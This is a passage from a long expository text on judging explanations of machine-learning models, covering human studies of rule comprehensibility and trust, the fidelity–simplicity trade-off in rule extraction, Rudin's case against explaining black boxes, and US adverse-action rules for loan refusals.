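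If Wang's explanation is right, a clerk at the bank might make fewer mistakes with the five self-contained rules than with the ordered list, even though the list has ten fewer conditions.

Layout also matters. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) tested people on the same kind of rules in different formats. Placing each feature in its own column, so that all the conditions on income line up, made people much faster without making them less accurate. Replacing the text of the conditions with small graphics had a more moderate effect on speed, again with no loss of accuracy. Neither change alters the number of rules or conditions, so none of the counts in the previous section would reflect the improvement.

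### When people find longer rules more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested which rules people say they prefer. In five experiments, they collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, including 1,002 in an experiment on rule length. In that experiment, participants saw a shorter and a longer rule that covered similar numbers of cases, and rated which was more plausible, meaning reasonable or likely to be true. In one pair, about edible mushrooms, the short rule used only smell, while the long one required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

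The table gives Kendall's τ, a correlation that is positive if people tended to prefer the longer rule and negative if they tended to prefer the shorter one.

| Subject of the rules | Judgments | τ | τ after testing "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 160 | −0.01 | – |
| Mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

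People did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four domains, and they preferred longer ones for cities and mushrooms. Part of this preference may come from misreading "and". In ordinary speech, "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, so readers may think each extra "and" makes a rule cover more cases, when it makes it cover fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment for cities and mushrooms with extra screening questions on the meaning of "and". The preference vanished for cities but remained for mushrooms. The extra questions also raised the share of people who failed the screening from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the second set of participants may have been more careful readers in general.

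These results are compatible with the finding that longer rules are slower to use. Lage and colleagues measured speed, Huysmans and colleagues also measured use, and Fürnkranz and colleagues measured how convincing people found the rules. A mushroom picker would need more time to check four features than one, but could still trust the answer more.

Familiarity with the subject may also affect which models people find understandable. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students which of two models was more understandable. The students favoured larger models for data on labour agreements, a subject they were expected to know something about, and smaller ones for data on contact lenses.

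People can also find an explanation convincing for poor reasons. In another experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told people how often each rule about films was right and how many films it covered. People's preferences correlated with the success rate (τ = 0.24) but not with the number of films (τ = −0.08), although a success rate based on 50 films is much less certain than one based on 1,000. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, list this neglect of sample size among twenty biases that could distort how people read rules. They suggest writing "80 out of 100" instead of "80%", because psychologists have found that people make fewer errors with frequencies. They also point out that someone who finds a rule plausible may have misunderstood it.

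### Whether people notice an unfaithful explanation

A customer who reads an explanation usually can't compare it with the network, so she has to judge it by whether it makes sense. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested what happens when an explanation doesn't make sense. They recruited 327 people to identify offensive tweets with the help of a classifier, and 286 gave usable answers.

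The study used three classifiers, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. The worst was a copy of the best, trained on reversed labels. Some participants saw each tweet with four words highlighted that had strongly influenced the classifier, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlighting. When the researchers kept only the highlighted words, the classifiers' output stayed the same for 97% to 100% of tweets with the influential words and for 72% to 77% with the random ones.

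The table shows average trust on a questionnaire, where higher means more trust.

| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy had the largest effect. Highlighting random words instead of influential ones reduced trust only for the 76% classifier, where it also lowered people's rating of how well they understood the system from 3.8 to 2.9. With the 97% classifier, people reported the same trust whether the highlighted words were influential or random, and more trust when no words were highlighted.

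Papenmeier and colleagues also measured trust through behaviour. Each participant labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled them again while seeing the classifier's answers. Switching from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one counted as trust. With the 97% classifier, people switched in 36% of possible cases when they saw influential words, 17% when they saw random words and 6% when they saw none. The faithful explanation therefore led people to accept more of the classifier's mistakes, even though they reported less trust than people who saw no explanation.

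These percentages rest on very few decisions. The classifier was so accurate that each participant had only about one wrong answer to copy. With about 32 people in each condition, 36% is at most a dozen people and 6% is about two. With the classifier that was 76% accurate, which made more mistakes, the three figures were 12%, 13% and 11%. Papenmeier and colleagues call this measure ambiguous and want further research to validate it.

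The experiment was also an easy test of whether people can detect an unfaithful explanation, because random words often look like nonsense. Papenmeier and colleagues did not test explanations that make sense but misrepresent the classifier, which they leave as a question for future work. Such explanations are more worrying for the bank, because they would give a customer no reason for doubt.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

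Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers should distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. If the network had refused Ben because of his postcode, his missed payment would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The postcode would be a faithful explanation, but a loan officer might reject it as absurd.

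People who judge an explanation by how they would have reasoned are prone to confirmation bias, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) gives an example from restaurant and shop reviews. Researchers had presented their method as better than its rivals because only theirs marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative in the phrase "used to be my favorite". A person would read the phrase that way, but if the model ignores "used to be", the explanation should show that.

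Measuring whether an explanation helps people decide does not settle how to measure its quality either. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people an image, the label a network had given it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Most participants also saw one kind of explanation. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions for ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 categories, and for a harder task with 120 dog breeds.

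| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap made without the network | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation are methods for finding the pixels that influenced the network. The heatmap in the fourth row came from a separate program that marks the most prominent object in any picture, so it contained no information about the network being explained. People did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM. If the researchers had compared only those two, they could not have told from people's decisions which one described the network.

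Seeing similar training images helped participants most on ImageNet but made them less accurate on dogs, where they often could not tell the breed in the examples from the breed in the picture. About two thirds of the labels in the test were wrong, because the researchers included many misclassified and deliberately altered images. A participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs.

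Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether three automatic scores could predict how well people did with each heatmap. The scores measure how closely a heatmap matches a box that annotators drew around the object. Their correlations with people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for the other combinations of method and dataset.

This is good evidence against using those scores as a proxy for usefulness, but it reveals little about fidelity. A heatmap can match the annotators' box perfectly even when the network relied on the background, so the scores are closer to measures of plausibility. The researchers also computed the correlations only from images the network had labelled correctly, where the right decision was always to accept. To find out whether fidelity predicts human performance, an analyst would need to take surrogates with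 a range of fidelity scores and test how well people predict the original model's output with each one.

### How rarely researchers run these tests

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of research papers and found 18,254 on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, tested an explanation with people.

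The true share is almost certainly higher. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" next to a word from a short list, which included "experiment", "test" and "interview" but not "study". It would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study", as well as the paper by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose abstract reports experiments with 3,800 "participants". Suh and colleagues argue that even if their figure were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had tested with users. That is about 60 papers, nearly half as many as Suh and colleagues found in the whole literature. One in five is still low for a field that aims to make models understandable to people.

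Many of the tests Suh and colleagues found were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Some researchers just asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, or compared their own explanation with one that contained obvious errors.

Payments to participants can be modest, although cost is the usual excuse for not testing explanations with people. Fürnkranz and colleagues analysed judgments that cost 7 cents each, or about $207 in total. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first three experiments, with 3,000 people, cost about $6,500 in flat payments. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes human evaluation as expensive, but also as slow and hard to reproduce, since different participants may give different answers.

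Participants recruited at those prices are members of the public, who are suitable for testing an explanation meant for bank customers but not one meant for specialists. The same 2024 review gives the example of a heatmap for a bullmastiff, a breed of dog. Someone who knows little about dogs may give a high score to a heatmap that highlights features common to all dogs, while an expert would look for the features that distinguish the breed. Specialists are harder to recruit. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated their experiment with machine-learning researchers, they had eleven participants, split between two kinds of explanation.

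The artificial tasks also limit how far the results apply to real decisions. Lage and colleagues invented aliens so that participants' knowledge could not affect the answers, which let them measure the effect of one extra line in an explanation. A loan officer knows a great deal about borrowers, and she may skip a condition she takes for granted or misread one that contradicts her experience. She may also have to answer for accepting a bad decision, while the participants who estimated apartment prices were paid the same however wrong they were.

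## Choosing between a more faithful and a simpler explanation

An analyst who extracts several rule lists from the bank's network will usually find that the longer lists agree with the network more often. She can test how much harder the longer lists are for loan officers to use, but she still has to choose one.

Fidelity and simplicity conflict because a longer list of rules can express everything a shorter one can, and more. If the analyst raises her limit from 4 rules to 12, the best available list can't become less faithful. Rao (2025) proves a general version of this in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measuring a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). A surrogate with a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the network must differ from it on at least one possible input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the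 same function and have the same complexity.

A network's Kolmogorov complexity depends on what it computes, not on how many weights it has. If a network with thousands of weights in effect only checks whether income is above $40,000, a single rule matches it perfectly, and the analyst doesn't have to choose between fidelity and simplicity. The analyst can also reduce the conflict by explaining the network only in a limited region of inputs, since Rao shows that a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate in its region.

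A better extraction method can make an explanation both more faithful and simpler. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* reports higher fidelity than a competing method on Cora, where its method used 77 rules and the competing method used 318, and on PubMed, where they used 31 and 153. On BAShapes, an artificial dataset, both methods had perfect fidelity, but the competing method used four rules and the paper's method used six.

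Extra complexity can even reduce fidelity on new inputs, presumably because the surrogate starts to memorise the inputs used to fit it. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) finds that as an explanation includes more features, its fidelity can peak early and then fall. Fidelity keeps rising for the paper's own method, FLEX, and the paper concludes that the number of features hardly matters for FLEX. But the paper scores FLEX on the inputs it was fitted to and the rival methods on new inputs. Adding features usually raises fidelity on the fitting inputs, so FLEX's rising scores are weak evidence for that conclusion.

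Explanations that make no predictions, such as heatmaps, involve a similar trade-off. Some methods smooth a heatmap to make it easier to read. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats the smoothed heatmap as an explanation of a hidden, smoother surrogate, and calls the difference between that surrogate and the network the explanation gap. The plain gradient has a gap of zero because it uses no surrogate.

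### A limit, a floor or a weight

Suppose the analyst has three lists, one with 4 rules and 88% fidelity, one with 12 rules and 93%, and one with 60 rules and 98%. She could set a size limit and take the most faithful list within it. If the limit were 15 rules, perhaps because only that many fit on a clerk's screen, she would choose the 12-rule list. Or she could set a minimum fidelity and take the shortest list that meets it. If the minimum were 95%, she would choose the 60-rule list.

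She could also combine the two qualities into one score:

score = fidelity − λ × number of rules

Here λ is the number of percentage points of fidelity that she would give up to remove one rule.

| List | Fidelity | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rules | 88% | 87.6 | 87.2 | **84.0** |
| 12 rules | 93% | 91.8 | **90.6** | 81.0 |
| 60 rules | 98% | **92.0** | 86.0 | 38.0 |

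Each list is the best choice at one of these values. Going from 12 rules to 60 gains 5 points, or about 0.10 points per added rule, so the 60-rule list is best only if λ is below about 0.10. Going from 4 rules to 12 gains 0.625 points per added rule, so the 4-rule list is best if λ is above 0.625. The 12-rule list is best in between.

The data don't determine λ, the number of points of fidelity to subtract for each rule. Testing more applicants would make the three fidelity estimates more precise, but the right penalty depends on who will read the list and how much a wrong explanation would harm them. λ also depends on the units. If the analyst writes fidelity as 0.88 instead of 88 and keeps λ at 0.1, each rule subtracts ten percentage points, and the shortest list scores highest by a wide margin.

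*Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends a weighted sum of this kind. LIME's general formula has the same form, although in practice LIME limits the number of features instead. The formula in *Context-Adaptive Inference* minimises a fidelity term, for which the paper suggests R². Minimising R² would select the least faithful surrogate, so the analyst has to reverse its sign. The paper also suggests what to do when none of the options is satisfactory. If simple surrogates fit badly, the analyst can try constraining their form instead of their size, for example by requiring that a higher income never hurts an applicant. If she needs a complex surrogate, she can add a readable summary.

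Limits on complexity and floors on fidelity are easier to defend than λ because people can say what they need in those terms. Townsend and colleagues suggest favouring explainability when a model advises someone like a doctor, who has to justify decisions to others, and favouring accuracy when a task is fully automated and not safety-critical. Rao proves that a limit and a floor describe the same trade-off curve. If the best list with at most 12 rules has 93% fidelity, then a floor of 93% can be met with 12 rules or fewer.

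### Drawing the whole curve

The analyst can postpone the choice by extracting lists of many lengths and plotting fidelity against size. Suppose she now has six.

| Rules | Fidelity | Keep? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | yes |
| 8 | 86% | no, the 4-rule list is shorter and more faithful |
| 12 | 93% | yes |
| 20 | 92% | no, the 12-rule list is shorter and more faithful |
| 30 | 94% | yes |
| 60 | 98% | yes |

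She goes through the lists from shortest to longest and keeps one only if it is more faithful than every shorter list. The lists she keeps form the Pareto frontier. *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025), which uses a frontier to choose between formulas for fluid flow, describes its members as solutions that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. She can discard the other lists without choosing a value for λ.

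A weighted score can miss part of the frontier. The 30-rule list beats the 12-rule list only if λ is below 0.056, and beats the 60-rule list only if λ is above 0.133, so no value of λ selects it, although a limit of 40 rules does. An analyst who tries many values of λ and plots the lists they select will therefore not see every reasonable option.

The bend in the curve, here at 12 rules, depends on how she draws the axis, so it is a weak reason to choose that point. The gain per added rule drops sharply after 12. On a logarithmic axis the drop is much smaller, because gaining the first 5 points requires tripling the list and gaining the next 5 requires quintupling it. She should also measure the chosen list again on fresh applicants, since the best of many scores is partly luck.

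### What NN2Rules lost by shortening its lists

*NN2Rules*, from 2022, is a useful example because its fidelity curve reaches 100%. The method goes through a network layer by layer to find the conditions under which each unit is active, then combines them into rules for when the network gives a positive answer. The researchers tested it on small networks with nine hidden units each, then dropped every rule that no training example satisfied.

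| Prediction | Complete list | Shortened list | Fidelity of shortened list | Fidelity on the network's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 12,802 rules | 553 rules | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraceptive use | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Acceptability of a car | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For income, about 4% of the rules gave 99.2% fidelity, and the other 12,249 added less than a point. For cars, removing only 19 rules lowered fidelity by 5.5 points. The researchers also plotted fidelity as they added rules, starting with those that covered the most training examples. The curve rose fastest for income, then contraception, nursery admission and cars. The curves don't start at zero because a list with no rules classifies every case as "no", which matches the network's output whenever that is also "no".

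The last column shows that a shortened list can have high overall fidelity and still fail to reproduce many of the network's mistakes. The shortened nursery list had 98.5% fidelity but reproduced only about half of the mistakes, while a simple version of TREPAN, with almost the same overall fidelity, reproduced 87.5%. The exact percentages mean little because they appear to be based on only 13 mistakes for the car data and 32 for the nursery data. Still, someone looking for the network's errors would do better to keep the complete list and search it by computer.

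The complete lists are also longer than they need to be. *NN2Rules* considers features in a fixed order, which can split one rule into several longer ones. Vidal and Schiffer's method for random forests, from *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), avoids such redundancy, but even the smallest perfectly faithful tree can be very deep. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that its depth can equal the sum of the depths of all the forest's trees, which for 100 trees of depth 3 would be 300 questions.

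In tests on six datasets, pruning these trees made them much simpler without making their predictions worse. But pruning removes the guarantee of perfect fidelity, so a pruned tree may predict as well as the model it explains and still disagree with it on some inputs.

### Selecting rules from a forest

Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, limit the size of the rule set instead. Every path through every tree in a forest is a candidate rule, so 500 trees with eight leaves each supply 4,000 candidates. They select rules with an integer program, an optimisation problem in which each rule is either included or excluded. The selected set must stay within the size limit and assign every training example to exactly one rule.

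Their objective also has a weight λ, but it balances a rule's errors on the true answers against its stability, meaning how many of its conditions recur elsewhere in the forest. They found that tuning it made a negligible difference and fixed it at 0.5. The objective does not include fidelity to the forest, so they measured fidelity afterwards and compared it with that of three other methods. The table gives averages over 14 classification datasets, with a limit of 4 rules, and 22 regression datasets, with a limit of 15.

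| Method | Rules, classification | Agreement with forest | Rules, regression | Squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonasera and Carrizosa | 3.98 | 89.3% | 8.44 | 0.047 |
| RuleFit | 3.24 | 90.3% | 10.21 | 0.047 |
| SIRUS | 3.61 | 94.6% | 11.50 | 0.092 |
| NodeHarvest | 2.48 | 82.1% | 7.99 | 0.065 |

In classification, Bonasera and Carrizosa's method is off the frontier, because RuleFit and SIRUS were each shorter and more faithful on average. In regression, only their method and NodeHarvest are on it. However, the frontier relies on rule counts, which are a flawed measure of simplicity. Each SIRUS rule has an "else" part and would count as two rules by Bonasera and Carrizosa's definition. RuleFit gives each rule a weight, and a reader has to add up the weights of all the rules that apply, whereas Bonasera and Carrizosa's lists usually require only one rule. In classification, their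 lists also shared at least one condition with 36% of the forest's trees, twice the percentage for RuleFit.

When the user has no size limit in mind, Bonasera and Carrizosa solve the problem for a range of list lengths and keep the list with the lowest loss on validation data. This selects the list that best predicts the true answers, which may not be the one that best describes the forest.

### Explaining a network or replacing it

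Whether that is a good way to choose depends on the purpose of extracting the rules. Zhou distinguishes extracting rules for a network, to understand how it works, from extracting rules using a network, to get a readable model that predicts well. Zhou had faced this choice with an earlier algorithm. One setting produced high fidelity and moderate accuracy, another produced the reverse, and the standard criteria gave no reason to prefer either.

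As in Carla's case, rules can't both copy a network's mistake and correct it. So if rules are more accurate than the network, raising their fidelity to 100% must make them less accurate. Zhou kept consistency and comprehensibility as criteria for both purposes, and made only the choice between fidelity and accuracy depend on the purpose.

Fidelity doesn't matter when the rules will replace the network for prediction, because the network is then used only to produce them. On the contraception data, the shortened *NN2Rules* list was right 65.4% of the time and the network 64.7%. A clinic that wanted a readable predictor would have no reason to restore the 1,930 omitted rules, but a researcher studying the network would. Training a network can be useful even if it is later discarded, since *NeuroRule* usually produced more accurate rules by learning from a network than a similar method did by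 learning from the original data.

The best size for an explanation can also depend on whether it is meant to describe the original program or replace it. Bewley describes experiments with decision trees that imitated car-driving programs. Medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest ones, although the largest scored above 99.9% on unseen test examples. A driving program's actions affect which situations it faces next, so one small deviation can lead the tree into situations that the original never encountered. The largest tree may therefore describe the original's behavior on its usual roads more accurately than a medium-sized tree, even though it drives less safely.

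Zhou considered prediction more important than understanding the network, reasoning that people tolerate opaque networks only because they are accurate. Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues that people should stop trying to explain opaque models for high-stakes decisions.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation can't have perfect fidelity, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can trust neither them nor the model. Rudin adds that even an explanation whose outputs match the model's may rely on different features, and gives COMPAS as an example.

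The alternative is a model that people can read directly, which is its own explanation and always faithful. Rudin argues that using such a model does not usually reduce accuracy when the data are structured and the features meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules based on age, past crimes and, in one rule, sex predicts rearrest equally well. Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of the forms will contain at least one.

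Rudin states the claim about perfect fidelity too strongly. The complete *NN2Rules* lists and born-again trees are perfectly faithful, but 12,802 rules are not much easier to read than the network. When a perfectly faithful list is short, Rudin's conclusion follows, and the bank should replace the network with the list, though it would have needed rule extraction to learn that such a list existed.

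The argument from 90% agreement is incomplete, because as long as the bank still has the network, it can run both models on Carla and withhold the surrogate's explanation if they disagree. Johansson and colleagues' fidelity intervals likewise identify whole groups of inputs where a tree is unreliable. But matching outputs don't show that the surrogate gives the right reason, so Rudin's point about features is the more serious objection.

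### Partial explanations and irreplaceable models

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. It cites a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray. The radiologists were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The paper also cites a 2021 study by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when the input changed.

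This is good evidence against the view that approximate explanations are useless. It is weaker evidence against Rudin, because the X-ray study compared the black box with and without highlighting and did not test a readable model. The results are also mixed. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues in which explanations made people and the system perform worse together. Hatherley and colleagues suggest safeguards such as having doctors make their own judgment first, which fits the results of the apartment-price experiments.

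Hatherley and colleagues also point out that doctors rely on explanations from human experts, which often don't match how the experts reached their judgments either. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a similar comparison, but concludes that explanations need clear bounds and systematic validation. That seems the better conclusion, since the faults of human explanations don't excuse a surrogate whose faults the bank could measure.

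Stating an explanation's limits helps less when the person giving it benefits from misleading the person receiving it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that most situations in which people ask for explanations involve such a conflict of interest, and that the methods are ambiguous enough to let the provider choose a convenient answer. A bank accused of discrimination could pick, from several equally faithful lists of factors, one that omits postcodes. A clerk and an engineer at the same bank don't have this conflict with each other.

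The other reply is that some models have no readable replacement. Rudin allows that such cases could exist, but had not met one in work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. Language and image generation are more likely candidates, and Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, offer a proof that applies to them. Leaving out constants and small terms, they show that

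E[−log *Q*(*Y*|*X*)] + E[length of explanation] ≥ E[*C*(*Y*|*X*)]

*Q*(*Y*|*X*) is the probability the model gives to the right output *Y* for input *X*, so the first term is small for a good model. *C*(*Y*|*X*) is the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the right output. The explanation has to be complete enough for a computer to work out the model's probabilities from it. The right output can then be reconstructed from the explanation plus a short correction, so the two together can't be shorter than the shortest program. A completely faithful explanation of a good model on a complex task must therefore be long.

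Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain only what matters for the application. Their result also limits Rudin's alternative of using a readable model. Such a model is a completely faithful explanation of itself, so if the task is complex enough, the model can't be both short and good at the task.

The proof doesn't help the bank, though, because the bank's only outputs are "approve" and "refuse". A program that prints one of two words is always short, so the right-hand side is tiny and the inequality rules out nothing. Nobody can calculate *C* for a real task, either. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that language is complex in this sense, and they support this by pointing out that before large language models, no system wrote text well.

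For loans, Rudin's advice is therefore the right place to start. The bank can fit a rule list directly to past repayments and compare its accuracy with the network's. If the difference is small, it should use the list. A better model would not help a regulator investigating last year's refusals, because she needs to know what the network did.

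## Choosing a measure for a given use, and why none is agreed

A regulator investigating last year's refusals has to decide how to judge an explanation of the network before she can rely on one. There are dozens of measures and no agreement on which to use. Four accounts of why are common: "explainability" may be one word for several qualities, understanding may depend too much on the reader and the task, the measures may be noisy, or the requirement itself may be incomplete because it doesn't settle what an explanation claims about the model. These accounts predict different patterns of disagreement, so evidence can help distinguish between them.

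### One word for several qualities

Fürnkranz and colleagues note that Kodratoff called interpretability ill-defined in 1994 and asked researchers to find an objective definition of comprehensibility. Lipton still called the term ill-defined in 2016. A bank that asks for an "interpretable" model might want a short rule list, rules that fit what its loan officers already know, or reasons that a customer can act on, and one model may not provide all three.

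Giving each quality its own name has helped with accuracy and with the fidelity of a classifier's surrogate, which both have standard formulas. It hasn't ended the disagreement, because researchers also differ on which qualities to include. Dembinsky and colleagues use seven: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues uses twelve, and some others use only two or three.

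Even measures of the same quality can conflict. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure faithfulness, yet they rank the two explanations of Ana's approval in opposite orders. Lipton's complaint therefore explains disputes between people who mean different things by "interpretable", but not those between people who all mean faithfulness.

### Different readers and tasks

Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that a doctor asking why a patient caught an infection may want to hear about the patient's other medical conditions, while the patient may want to hear about habits. Dembinsky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which people's ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and their cultural background.

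This is a good reason not to expect a universal threshold for comprehensibility, but it doesn't directly explain why formulas that involve no reader give conflicting results. For example, the comprehensiveness of Ana's payment record is 0.35 whoever reads the explanation. The reader still matters indirectly, because what they plan to do with an explanation affects which formula is relevant to them.

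### Noise

Some of the disagreement is noise, as Tomsett and colleagues' reliability tests suggest. Psychologists have a formula for estimating how much. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the reliabilities of two measures, meaning how well each correlates with itself when an evaluator repeats it on the same explanations. If both measures capture the same quantity and their errors are independent, the correlation between them should be about

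√(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

With reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, the expected correlation is 0.72. If the evaluator observes 0.70, noise can account for nearly all the disagreement. If she observes 0.20, the measures are probably capturing different things. She can also draw more samples. If noise is the only problem, both reliabilities will rise and the two measures will converge. (Errors that the measures share, such as a network's erratic response to the same unnatural inputs, can make them agree for the wrong reason.)

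Noise can't fully explain why measures conflict, because they can conflict without it. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a four-feature model in which every score can be calculated exactly, yet infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first.

### Three levels of disagreement

Shanklin and colleagues use a distinction from the social sciences, where researchers have long argued about how to measure concepts such as democracy. People can disagree about the concept, about how to specify it for a particular use, or about how to estimate a quantity they have already specified.

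| Level | What people disagree about | Example | Evidence that the dispute is at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | which facts about the model matter | one evaluator wants the explanation to match the network's internal computation, another only its response to changed inputs | each rejects the other's evidence as irrelevant |
| Specification | what the explanation claims, which inputs to compare, how to combine the results | "her income was enough" or "her income was needed" | exact scores still conflict, and stating the purpose favours one of them |
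| Indicator | how to estimate an agreed quantity | two ways of sampling similar applicants | the scores converge as the estimates improve |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight measures they studied disagree mainly because they are specified differently. All eight evaluate an explanation using the model's scores on the original input and on altered inputs, which suggests a shared concept. The three-part scheme also reproduces each measure's rankings exactly, so the team concludes that the measures define different quantities rather than estimate the same quantity with different accuracy.

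Neither point is conclusive. The scheme allows only measures that use the model's scores, so a measure based on the network's internal computation could not have been among the eight. Exact reproduction doesn't rule out a dispute about estimation. Two evaluators might both be trying to estimate what the network would do if it didn't know Ana's income, but use different formulas because one sets her income to zero and the other sets it to the average. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement value could belong to either level.

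Their better argument, which doesn't depend on the scheme, is that nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate without knowing what it means. An explanation that only names Ana's income could mean several things. Its purpose sometimes shows which meaning is intended, but calling it "faithful" does not.

### What US law requires of a refusal

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusals since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. The details are in Regulation B and its official interpretation, for which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, is responsible. The interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, says several things that bear on measurement:

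- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one.
- There is no required number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender can name a factor without saying how it counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- The lender can choose the method for selecting reasons. One acceptable method finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. Another uses the average of all applicants. Any method with substantially similar results to either is also acceptable.

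These requirements still applied in December 2026, although the CFPB had made many related changes. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders using black-box models must give applicants accurate reasons, just as other lenders must. In a note, the agency added that lenders who use approximate explanations must be able to validate them. The CFPB withdrew the circular in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the withdrawal did not change the statute or the official interpretation.

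On April 22, 2026, the agency issued a rule that changed other parts of Regulation B but kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on intentional discrimination. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", which had allowed claims against policies that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the rule took effect on July 21. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations sued over these changes on October 29.

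State law can add to these duties. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and to let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A customer could then find an error that her list of reasons doesn't mention, but she would still need the list to know which data mattered most.

### Choosing two reasons out of four

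In 2022, Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for selecting the reasons listed in a refusal notice, and the company later filed a patent application for the method. It starts from an approved reference profile, switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and records how much each switch raises the predicted log-odds of default. A factor's Shapley value is the average of its effects over every order of switching, and the notice lists the factors with the largest values.

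Shanklin and colleagues test this method on an invented applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of the available credit) together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record.

| Factor | Shapley value | Drop in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this factor |
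|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | 9.5 | 13.5 |

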